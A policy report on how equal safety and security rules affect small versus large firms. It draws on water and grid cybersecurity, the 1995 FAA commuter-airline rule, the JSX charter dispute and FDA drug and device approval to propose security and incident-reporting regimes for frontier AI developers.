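In the summer of 2026, attackers exploited basic security weaknesses. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI after 27 July, and some of the attacks disrupted operations, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026). Minnesota reported attacks on more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July, but had not yet established how many were disrupted. Federal agencies described industrial controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, with passwords that the first person to connect could change.

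Two bills would give different bodies the job of setting cybersecurity standards for water utilities. The Water Cyber Shield Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced in August, would let EPA set tiered standards, inspect utilities and order repairs. H.R. 2594, from 2025, would create an organisation like NERC, made up largely of water utilities, to write and enforce standards with EPA's approval. Neither bill had advanced by late August. In September the White House presented a partnership in Texas as a national model (Geller, 2026, *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*).

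### Compliance and successful attacks

Audits mostly show whether organisations follow the rules. FERC's staff have repeatedly found that most of the grid procedures they examined met the standards, but also found possible violations. Water utilities have done worse. In May 2024, EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated basic requirements of the 2018 law. Auditors cited in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) say federal agencies have not taken all the steps required of them to protect industrial equipment.

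Some audits look for weaknesses directly. In November 2024, EPA's inspector general reported on an external scan of 1,062 drinking water systems. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which together served about 27 million people. This comes closer to measuring security, but it doesn't show whether anyone exploited the weaknesses.

It is harder to tell whether the rules reduce attacks, because they also change the share of attacks that companies report. Suppose a sector has 100 successful attacks a year and reports 20% of them, so officials hear of 20. If a new rule halves the attacks to 50 and raises the reporting rate to 80%, officials will hear of 40, and attacks will appear to have doubled.

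Researchers could compare grid sites just above and below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but no published study seems to have done so. Comparing the grid with water systems would be less reliable, because attackers may choose water systems for reasons unrelated to regulation.

In March 2019 an attacker used a known flaw to make a US grid operator's firewalls restart repeatedly over about ten hours. The control centre lost contact with some power plants for up to five minutes at a time, but customers did not lose power. The centre was classed as low-impact, so the operator had no duty to look for patches there. The water attacks in 2026 also relied on simple weaknesses. These incidents suggest that a few basic duties for exempt or lightly regulated operators could prevent some attacks, but they don't show how many.

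### Costs for small utilities

TSA estimated that its permanent rule would cost the 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators $2.14 billion over ten years, or about $730,000 per operator per year. The average for pipeline and rail operators would be higher, because the 71 bus operators would only have to report incidents.

Rules that require only incident reporting are much cheaper. A proposed federal rule would require about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It would cost industry an estimated $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year per organisation. Most small businesses would be exempt unless they met criteria for their sector, such as running a particularly important service.

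Overlapping rules add to the cost. A pipeline company with a port terminal might have to report the same incident under three sets of rules, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a GAO panel where participants raised the problem again. However, the Congressional Research Service found no clear count of how many sites would face all three sets of rules.

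For a utility with 5,000 customers, $730,000 a year is $146 per customer. Regulators often let utilities recover the cost of required security through customers' bills. A small AI developer cannot count on recovering such costs, because its customers can switch to another model.

Exempting small utilities avoids the cost but leaves their customers exposed. The government could instead help pay for security. The Water Cyber Shield Act would add $300 million a year to federal water funds for cybersecurity. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends federal money to help local utilities and other vulnerable organisations find and fix software flaws.

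### When the information-sharing law lapsed

Defenders in all three sectors use information about attacks from other organisations, such as the internet address an attack came from. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share such information from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims, and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws. A bank, for example, can warn a competitor about an attack without worrying that a court will treat the warning as collusion.

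Congress gave the law a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Congress revived the law on 12 November, let it lapse again for several days after 30 January 2026, and then extended it to the end of September.

Companies could still share information during the lapse, but without the law's explicit protections. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that losing these protections could make companies less willing to share with the government and each other. The government kept its automated system for exchanging warnings online, fulfilling a promise reported in Bloomberg Law's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025).

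Accounts conflict on whether sharing fell during the lapse. About a month in, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the system, said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). But Michael Centrella, an executive at the security company SecurityScorecard, wrote in CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025) that sharing through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. He cited preliminary data from unnamed industry groups and federal partners.

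A third figure is probably a forecast later repeated as fact. Tews (2025), in *Restoring America's Cyber Shield*, wrote that the expiry had led to an estimated 80% drop but cited no source. The Cipher Brief used the same number for what experts feared could happen.

Even an accurate count might not reveal the law's effect. The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), published just before the lapse, shows how much the automated system's volume changed while the law was fully in force.

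| Year | Warnings and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 10.3 million |

Sharing fell 92% in 2022, mainly because one federal participant stopped sharing. Most of the increase in 2024 came from one private security platform, which supplied more than eight million items that year. If that platform had left in October 2025, sharing could have fallen by over 70% even if every other company had continued as before. The number of participants had already fallen from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024.

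Michael Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, has not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal of the information-sharing law. But he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This fits the earlier hospital example, because established members have already paid for their legal agreements and software, while new ones have not.

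The cyber information-sharing law was still in force in early December 2026, but a stopgap funding bill had extended it only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The White House wants a simple ten-year renewal, and 35 business groups asked for the same in November, according to Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate version does not have one.

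The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law. He wants any long renewal to limit how officials can press social media companies to remove posts, a separate issue from sharing technical warnings. Because the law has an expiry date, an opponent can demand something unrelated in return for renewing it.

### Which features suit AI developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines seven US security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It draws on them to outline four ways to improve security at AI developers, mainly against theft, misuse and tampering.

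| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers based their ratings on judgement, not measurement. They rated industry certification low partly because companies could decline to join, and an industry body might weaken its standards to attract them. But industry can also draft standards that government then makes compulsory, as happens with the power grid.

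Letting companies vote on their own standards would probably work less well for frontier AI. NERC's standards cover many hundreds of companies, most of which don't compete with each other. If seven frontier developers each had a vote and a standard needed two-thirds, any three could block it. It would be safer for a government agency to write the standards and take public comments on its drafts.

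The grid's impact levels are easier to adapt. A regulator could impose its full set of duties on a developer if tests showed that its model could carry out serious attacks, and a short list otherwise. The hypothetical $300 million lab would then have the same duties as a larger company with an equally dangerous model. The regulator would still have to consider combined risks, since an attacker can run thousands of copies of a model that looks fairly harmless on its own.

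Requiring a regulator to approve each developer's security plan, as TSA does for pipeline operators, would also fill a gap in the state AI laws, which let developers choose weak promises. RAND's government-enforced option includes a similar review, along with inspections and independent attempts to break in. If a developer falls short, the regulator can order corrections and increase penalties before it suspends operations. Designing a plan may be expensive for a small developer, so the regulator could publish a standard one that any company may adopt.

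An AI regulator would need clear authority from Congress. Those who challenged EPA's memorandum argued that the agency lacked it. The regulator would also need a way to update the rules while keeping them predictable, which US nuclear regulation addresses by limiting new requirements for existing plants. Lawmakers who want to reconsider the rules regularly can schedule reviews and keep the existing duties in force until they agree on new ones.

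## The 1995 rule that put small airlines under the same standards as large ones

Until the mid-1990s, a US airline that flew small aircraft could follow looser safety rules than one that flew large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended most of the difference in December 1995, under a policy called "one level of safety". Airlines are a better test of how equal rules affect competition than power grids or water systems, because passengers can often choose another carrier.

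### Two sets of rules

Before the 1995 rule, scheduled flights in aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats came under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, called the airline rules here. Flights in smaller aircraft came under Part 135, the air-taxi rules, which were less strict about training, equipment and support from the ground. The division dated from the 1950s, when a typical air-taxi operator had fewer than five aircraft and rarely flew to a schedule, according to the final rule, the FAA's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995).

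In the late 1960s, manufacturers began building aircraft that stayed under the weight limit for air taxis but could hold nearly 20 passengers. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, large airlines gave up many routes to small towns, and commuter airlines took them over. Some manufacturers kept new models to 19 seats to avoid stricter design standards, much as French firms stopped at 49 workers. By 1993, more than 25 million passengers a year were flying under the air-taxi rules. Many bought their tickets from a major airline, which sold the commuter flight as its own.

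Between December 1993 and December 1994, 38 people died in three commuter aircraft crashes, at Hibbing in Minnesota, Columbus in Ohio and Raleigh-Durham in North Carolina. In November 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended applying the airline rules to all scheduled flights on aircraft with 20 or more seats. For aircraft with 10 to 19 seats, it recommended the same rules or their equivalent "wherever possible".

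Opponents replied that pilot error had caused all three crashes, so the new rules would not have prevented them. The FAA answered that most accidents involve human error, and that several of the airline rules deal with it directly. For example, an airline needs a licensed dispatcher on the ground who checks the weather, fuel and route and must agree with the captain that the flight is safe.

### What operators had to change

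The 1995 rule moved scheduled passenger flights in planes with 10 to 30 seats, and in jets of any size, to the airline rules. The air-taxi rules still covered helicopters, propeller planes with nine or fewer seats, and on-demand charters with up to 30 seats. Operators had between 90 days and 15 years to make the changes.

| Time after publication | Examples of what operators had to do |
|---|---|
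| 90 days | Submit a plan for the transition |
| 15 months | Employ licensed dispatchers, name a director of safety, fit weather radar |
| 2 years | Fit smoke detectors in lavatories, carry flotation cushions or life vests |
| 4 years | Fit an indicator that shows whether the heater on the airspeed sensor is working |
| 15 years | Meet take-off performance standards in older models, fit fire-resistant seat cushions |

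A companion rule, the FAA's *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995), put commuter pilots under the airlines' training standards. FlightGlobal reported that the agency had compromised on several equipment issues and extended some of the deadlines.

The FAA had a safety reason for the longest delays. It expected a sudden deadline to push many operators of 10-to-15-seat aircraft into models with nine or fewer seats, which had an accident rate 14 times as high. The International Airline Passengers Association objected that the rule left out these smaller aircraft, the least safe in scheduled service.

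Tour operators at the Grand Canyon had replaced their six- to nine-seat aircraft with 19-seat models, and had paid for collision-avoidance and terrain-warning equipment that rivals flying smaller aircraft didn't need. They said the new rule would force them back into small aircraft. The FAA still applied the rule to their scheduled flights, but gave operators of older models 15 years to meet the performance standards.

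### Costs and expected benefits

FAA economists estimated that the rule would cost $117.8 million over 15 years, or $75 million after discounting future costs at 7% a year. That would add 62 cents to an average one-way fare on a 10-to-19-seat aircraft and 30 cents on a 20-to-30-seat one. The estimate for the original proposal had been $275 million, but the agency then delayed or dropped requirements for some expensive equipment.

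The burden was heavier for small operators. A basic dispatch system cost at least $13,000 a year, or $13,000 per aircraft for an operator with one aircraft and $650 per aircraft for an operator with 20. The FAA calculated that a small operator with only 10-to-19-seat aircraft would pay an average of $61,900 a year for the whole rule. This was below the agency's $67,000 threshold for a "significant economic impact" on such a firm, so it concluded that the rule would not have one.

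To estimate the benefit, the agency compared commuter aircraft with slightly larger ones that already followed the airline rules.

| Passenger seats | Rules | Accidents per 100,000 departures, 1986–94 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | Air-taxi | 0.32 |
| 20–30 | Air-taxi | 0.17 |
| 31–60 | Airline | 0.13 |

Comparing accidents per departure is fairer than comparing them per mile, because accidents are concentrated around take-off and landing and commuter flights are short. The FAA left out accidents that the rule could not have prevented, such as those caused by turbulence. It estimated that closing the gap completely would prevent 67 accidents in 15 years, for a discounted benefit of $350 million. By that estimate, the rule would pay for itself if it closed 21% of the gap.

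The FAA acknowledged that some of the gap had nothing to do with the rules. It also expected two other measures to help prevent the same 67 accidents: the training rule, which would cost $34 million, and a proposal on pilot fatigue, which was supposed to save airlines $51 million. With that saving, the three measures together had to close only 17% of the gap to break even. But the FAA withdrew the fatigue proposal in 2009 without adopting it, and without the saving, the other two rules had to close 31%.

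### Did accidents fall?

The NTSB recorded about 0.3 commuter accidents per 100,000 departures in 1996 and about 1.1 in 1998, while the rate for scheduled flights under the airline rules stayed near 0.4. The commuter rate rose because the category changed. In March 1997 the larger commuter aircraft moved into the airline figures, which left mainly aircraft with nine or fewer seats in the commuter category. These rates include turbulence and other accidents that the FAA excluded, so they can't be compared with the table above.

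A fair test would follow the 10-to-30-seat aircraft through the change, but no published study seems to have done so. Even then, three other developments would make the result hard to interpret:

- The commuter accident rate was already falling. In 1993 it was a quarter of the 1980 rate, a drop of about 10% a year. At that pace it would have fallen by another 41% in five years without any new rule.
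- Regional jets with about 50 seats began to replace propeller aircraft in the 1990s. They were large enough to come under the airline rules anyway.
- Some major airlines already made their commuter partners exceed the air-taxi rules, although the FAA noted that none of the partners met every airline standard.

The rule probably mattered most for independent operators, which had no large partner to insist on higher standards. But it did not guarantee that small airlines' work would be as good as that of large ones. In January 2003 a 19-seat Air Midwest aircraft crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, and killed 21 people, after a contractor's mechanic misadjusted a flight control. Investigators criticised the airline's and the FAA's oversight of the maintenance.

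### Small operators and small towns

The FAA thought "few, if any" operators would stop commuter flights. It forecast that the number of operators would rise from 63 in 1996 to 73 in 2010, while the fleet of 10-to-19-seat aircraft would shrink from 673 to 543. Operators were much more pessimistic. The Alaska Air Carriers Association predicted fare increases of 67% to 100%, in a state where many villages have no road. Samoa Air, whose longest flight took 35 minutes, said that a dispatcher would add cost without adding safety.

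There seems to be no reliable count of how many operators closed, merged or changed aircraft because of the rule, or of how many towns lost flights. Aircraft with 19 seats almost disappeared from US scheduled service in the two decades after the rule, and production of one of the main models, the Beech 1900D, ended in 2002. The rule made these aircraft more expensive to run, but large airlines were also choosing bigger partners with regional jets, and demand fell after the September 2001 attacks.

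The best-documented example involves a later rule that required co-pilots to have more experience. In 2014 Great Lakes Airlines removed ten seats from some of its 19-seat aircraft so that it could return to the air-taxi rules and hire less experienced co-pilots. Passengers still flew in the same model of aircraft, but the pilots no longer had to meet the airline standard. The airline blamed the new requirement for a shortage of pilots and ended flights to several towns in Iowa and North Dakota. It stopped flying in 2018.

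### Pilot experience and cargo airlines

The requirement that Great Lakes avoided was a response to a crash in February 2009. A Colgan Air flight stalled near Buffalo, New York, after the captain reacted wrongly to a warning, and 50 people died. Colgan, a small regional airline flying for Continental, already had to follow the airline rules. The crash drew attention to differences those rules allowed, including in pay, training and how tired pilots were when they reported for work.

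Congress responded to the Colgan crash with a 2010 law that led the FAA to require most airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Military pilots and some graduates need fewer. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours, so the crash is weak evidence for the 1,500-hour requirement. US airlines did not have another crash on that scale until January 2025, but training, fatigue rules and technology had also changed.

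The FAA adopted new rules to limit pilot fatigue in December 2011, but only for passenger airlines. It estimated that including cargo airlines would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth between $20 million and $33 million. In August 2013, a UPS cargo plane crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots, and investigators listed fatigue among the contributing factors.

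The cargo exclusion is defensible if equal rules mean equal duties for equal expected harm, since a cargo crash usually kills far fewer people than a passenger crash. It is harder to defend if the danger is an exhausted pilot bringing a large aircraft in to land over a city. People writing AI rules face a similar choice between basing them on what a model can do and basing them on how many people would probably be harmed if it went wrong.

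### The dispute over JSX

JSX sells seats on 30-seat jets from private terminals. It publishes a timetable, but it operates under the air-taxi rules because its flights legally count as charters. A separate company, Delux Public Charter, operates the aircraft, according to One Mile at a Time's *FAA Cracks Down On “Public Charter” Loophole, Bad News For JSX*. The Air Current noted that a scheduled airline with the same jets would need to follow the airline rules.

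American Airlines, Southwest Airlines and the Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to close what they called a loophole. In August 2023 the agency said it was considering new definitions that would move some of these charters to the airline rules. AIN (2023), an aviation news service, reported that operators had used the charter authority for 45 years. Six aviation groups complained that the plan was not based on data (AIN's *Aviation Orgs Question FAA over Proposed Public Charter Overhaul* (2023)).

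The plan drew more than 60,000 comments. JSX called it a "regulatory barrier to entry" designed to protect influential companies, as quoted in FLYING's *FAA Moves to Restrict Public Charter Flights*. An official at the business aviation lobby NBAA (2024) said the issue felt like "anti-competitive airline tactics masquerading as safety and security policy".

Both sides have a reasonable argument. A passenger who books a seat on a published flight takes much the same risk whether or not the flight is legally a charter, and in 1995 the FAA wrote that nothing justified two standards for scheduled flights with ten or more seats. The large airlines' request was therefore consistent with the policy. But the exemption had existed for decades, and the airlines campaigned against it after a successful competitor had grown in their home market around Dallas.

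Carpenter's standard for regulatory capture would require critics to show that the change moved policy away from the public interest. Whether it did depends on which airline rules JSX would have to adopt. View from the Wing, a blog sympathetic to JSX, explains that the company can employ captains who have retired from large airlines and co-pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours. Ending those options would make pilots harder to find, and the safety benefit is uncertain. Requirements for dispatchers and rest are more clearly connected to safety and would restrict the supply of pilots less.

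Accident records are unlikely to settle the matter soon. A charter company making 50,000 flights a year would expect one accident about every 12 years at the old rate for 20-to-30-seat commuters, and one every 15 years at the rate for slightly larger aircraft under the airline rules. At either rate, it could go a decade without an accident.

The FAA announced in June 2024 that it would draft the new definitions because some charters appeared to operate like airlines "under less-rigorous safety regulations" (FAA (2024)). It also planned to explore a separate authority for scheduled flights with 10 to 30 seats. JSX welcomed that idea and said more than half of its charter markets used airports without large network airlines, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA will craft regulations for public air charters*. This authority could require dispatchers and rest limits without copying every rule for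 large airlines.

In July 2022, SkyWest Charter, an affiliate of the regional carrier SkyWest Airlines, applied to run a similar business, flying 30-seat jets without the usual limit of four weekly flights per route. The pilots' union called the plan "subterfuge" to avoid the experience rule for co-pilots. Aviation Week's *Point Of Law* reports that the Transportation Department approved the application on 29 August 2025 and found that no opponent had supplied empirical evidence of higher risk. The department also said that competition was not part of its decision.

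SkyWest Charter promised to use two fully qualified captains on each flight, employ dispatchers and follow the airlines' rest limits. These commitments address much of the union's objection, but they are voluntary, and the department asked for only one progress report, in the first year. A permanent rule would apply the same protections to JSX and to any later competitor.

The FAA appears not to have issued a final rule on charters by early December 2026, and was still reviewing the matter, according to the aviation website Avi-Go. JSX continues to expand and plans a daily service between Dallas and Teterboro, near New York City, from 17 February 2027 (ch-aviation's *JSX to launch daily service between Teterboro and Dallas*). If the large airlines wanted to use the FAA to remove a competitor, they have not succeeded so far, but JSX still has to invest without knowing whether the agency will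 redefine its business.

### Incident reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots, mechanics and controllers don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year. Separately, aircraft operators of every size must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The board investigates and makes recommendations,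 and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules.

Broad participation in safety reporting matters because each airline rarely encounters uncommon problems. Suppose a confusing instruction nearly causes a crash once in 200,000 flights. An airline with 20,000 flights a year would see this about once a decade, but 50 such airlines together would see it about five times a year. Small airlines gain the most from shared reports because they have the least experience of their own, and reports cost little to file. Holding all airlines to the same rule is therefore easier to justify for reporting than for expensive equipment.

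In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) drew on aviation, nuclear power and biological research to design mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it, compared with 72 hours for most incidents under the New York and Illinois laws.

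For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's network. If a researcher then found a bypass that let the model do so in a test, the developer would have to report it even though nobody was harmed. California's definition usually wouldn't cover this kind of near miss. However, a developer could reduce its reporting duties by making vague claims, so someone outside the company would need to review those claims before release.

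Under Ortega's proposal, a single government agency could investigate the model, coordinate an emergency response, and order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. US aviation divides these powers between the NTSB and the FAA. Orders to all developers could spread a lesson faster than United's warning, which stayed inside the airline. But keeping the two agencies separate lets NTSB investigators criticise the FAA, as they did after the Charlotte crash.

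The proposal covers only models that the public can already use, though Ortega noted that developers could also write national security cases for models they use internally. Without that extension, the proposal would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model.

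## Drug and device approval and the size of firms

Since 1962, every company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States, whatever its size, has had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. Researchers have compared the effects of regulation on large and small companies more directly for drugs than for airlines or power grids. Economic studies of drug regulation provide some of the strongest evidence that an equal rule can help large firms at the expense of small ones.

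### What changed in 1962

A 1938 law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to reject an application, which it could extend to 180, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug. Similarly, under OpenAI's June plan for federal testing, a model could be released if the deadline was missed.

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug companies that charged high prices for slightly altered medicines and exaggerated what those medicines could do. His proposals might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the existing law, but a company had given it to American doctors for experimental use.

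The 1962 amendments made four main changes:

- A company had to prove that a drug was effective for the use it claimed.
- It had to send the FDA a plan before testing a drug on people, and the agency could change or stop the tests.
- It could advertise only the effects it had proved.
- The FDA no longer had to meet a deadline to keep a drug off the market.

The requirement to prove effectiveness has lasted more than 60 years, but the FDA has changed how much proof it accepts. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* reports that 81% of approvals in 1995–97 had support from at least two main trials, compared with 53% in 2015–17. Over the same period, the share with a trial of at least six months rose from 26% to 46%.

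### How many useful drugs were lost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that no company has sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than were actually introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

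The shortfall would do little harm if the missing drugs didn't work. In that case, Peltzman reasoned, drugs introduced before 1962 should have lost customers faster than later ones, because doctors and patients would abandon drugs that disappointed them. Over four years he found almost no difference. He estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on a harsh reading of expert reviews, they saved at most $150 million by avoiding ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

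The American Medical Association's expert reviews allow a rough check. Peltzman marked a drug as questionable if the reviewers doubted that it worked or if a cheaper alternative seemed at least as good. He marked 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The table applies those shares to the average number of new drugs.

| | 1951–62 | 1963–70 |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs a year | 41.5 | 16.1 |
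| Share that was questionable | 20% | 10% |
| Questionable drugs a year | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Other drugs a year | 33.2 | 14.6 |

By this estimate, almost three-quarters of the missing drugs would have been useful. But it leaves out new combinations and rebranded versions of older drugs, which fell from about 298 a year to 94. The association was much more critical of combinations. A later government review judged about 30% of more than 3,400 products from 1938 to 1962 ineffective.

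Peltzman's sales test also assumes that doctors can tell whether a drug works by prescribing it. This is difficult when many patients recover without treatment, which is why researchers compare treated patients with an untreated group.

### Was innovation falling anyway?

In one of the FDA's two replies to its critics, its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable. But Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), reported that drugs introduced in the previous five years fell from 20% of sales in 1961 to 5.5% in 1971. Such a drop would be surprising if only unimportant drugs had disappeared.

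The FDA also argued that researchers had already found the easiest drugs, so innovation was slowing everywhere. Companies might also have become more cautious after thalidomide, and better safety tests cost more. Peltzman's model didn't account for any of these factors.

Grabowski and his co-authors compared the US with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific problems but did not have to prove that their drugs were effective until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. If the US decline would have matched Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

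The comparison with Britain may understate the effect of the American rules. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and its companies developed many drugs with American customers in mind, so regulation may have caused some of the British decline.

Peltzman probably overstated the amendments' effect, but the British comparison still indicates that it was large. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), a report for Congress, concluded from these and other studies that stricter regulation had made drugs slower and more expensive to develop, but that it was unclear by how much.

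### Why large drug companies gained

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used the British comparison again, but separated American companies by how much they spent on research.

Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest companies had only moderate declines, which their sales gains more than offset. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, sales of new drugs from large American companies rose substantially between 1960 and 1980, while those from smaller American companies and from British ones rose little or not at all. Thomas attributed the large companies' gains to reduced competition.

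For example, suppose a large company introduces five drugs a year that earn $20 million each, for a total of $100 million. A new rule cuts its output to four drugs and adds $3 million in testing costs for each. If enough rivals give up to raise earnings to $30 million per drug, the company takes in $120 million and spends $12 million on the extra tests, leaving $108 million, or $8 million more than before.

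A small company with $10 million a year for research could develop a $20 million drug every two years. If a new approval rule doubles the cost, the company can develop one only every four years. Its investors may not wait that long, and a single failure could close the company.

A large company can profit from a rule it didn't lobby for. Peltzman found it hard to explain the amendments as a device for limiting competition, and they grew out of hearings that were hostile to the industry. Thomas's results show that a safety rule can favour incumbents, but they don't meet Carpenter's standard for regulatory capture, which includes proof of intent.

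Other research makes the effect on competition less certain. The economist Peter Temin expected regulation to produce fewer, larger and more profitable drug companies. He found substantial growth in company size in the 1950s and 1960s, but little consolidation or increase in profitability. Temin may have looked too early, because Steven Wiggins found that the amendments did not reduce the number of new drugs until the 1970s. New science may also have favoured large laboratories, but that would explain Thomas's results only if it helped large American companies more than British ones.

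### The first medical device of its kind

Drug companies know roughly what kind of trial the FDA expects, but medical devices are more varied, and a pacemaker needs different tests from a breast implant. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new type spent 34% longer in the approval process than its first competitor. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the competitor.

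Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the cost of the delay at about $6.7 million and the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market at $94 million. Later versions of a drug take slightly longer to approve than the first.

Stern found many long delays for devices that used familiar technology but belonged to a new product category, so new technology was not the main reason for the delay. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* explains that FDA staff were unsure how to assess the results, and companies were unsure which data to collect.

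After the FDA published formal guidance for nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of this improvement may have come from the FDA's growing experience with each type of device. The saving is nearly as long as the first device's 7.2-month delay, so unsettled requirements could account for a large share of that delay. But the figure measures time saved by later applicants, so it does not show what that share is.

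Small companies were less likely to go first. Private companies with less than $500 million in revenue, also the cutoff in the state AI laws, produced 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones. A company with no other product has no income while it waits for approval. The company that goes first also helps its competitors, who can learn from its application what the FDA wants.

Relaxing the requirements can help small companies as well. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device types that the FDA moved to a less strict category and found that innovation increased most at smaller companies with less regulatory experience. But testing also helps patients and doctors. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compared device rules in the US and EU and found that stricter American testing produced useful information. In the study's economic model, the American level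 of testing was about right, while the EU would have benefited from more.

### Lower costs under the same standard

Governments can reduce the cost of approval for small companies without requiring less proof, most simply by waiving fees. Drug companies have paid for part of the FDA's review since 1992. The medical review *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* gives the application fee as $100,000 in 1993 and about $2.4 million in 2016. A company with fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, can usually have the fee waived for its first application.

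There seems to be no good study of whether the waivers bring more small companies into the market. The effect is probably small, because developing a drug often costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Faster reviews may have helped small companies more. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law that introduced fees. A company that spends $2 million a month while it waits would save $24 million if the review took 12 months less, which is ten times the 2016 fee.

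Better funding may also have made reviews more equal. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes Olson's finding that larger and more experienced companies got faster reviews, but that this advantage shrank after the fees began. But Carpenter and others found that company characteristics had little or no influence on approval times.

Scientific advice can replace some of the experience that a small company lacks. Under rules from 1987, a company can meet FDA staff before its final trials to discuss what evidence it will need, and the agency keeps a written record of any agreement. A typical application at the time ran to 100,000 pages, so a company that discovered a missing study at the end could lose years. In an agreement, the FDA and device makers also said they expected early contact to shorten reviews, but this was a goal rather than a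 measured result.

The evidence for published guidance is better, because Stern measured approval times before and after it appeared. The FDA writes the guidance once, and every later applicant can use it. However, guidance needs to be specific. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examined a 2007 FDA report on nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles or devices to treat disease. It found that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to applications, especially on the newest topics.

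Drugs for rare diseases have too few customers to pay for their trials. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 therefore offers a tax credit for trials and seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease. It generally applies to diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies brought about ten such drugs to market in the decade before the act and have introduced hundreds since.

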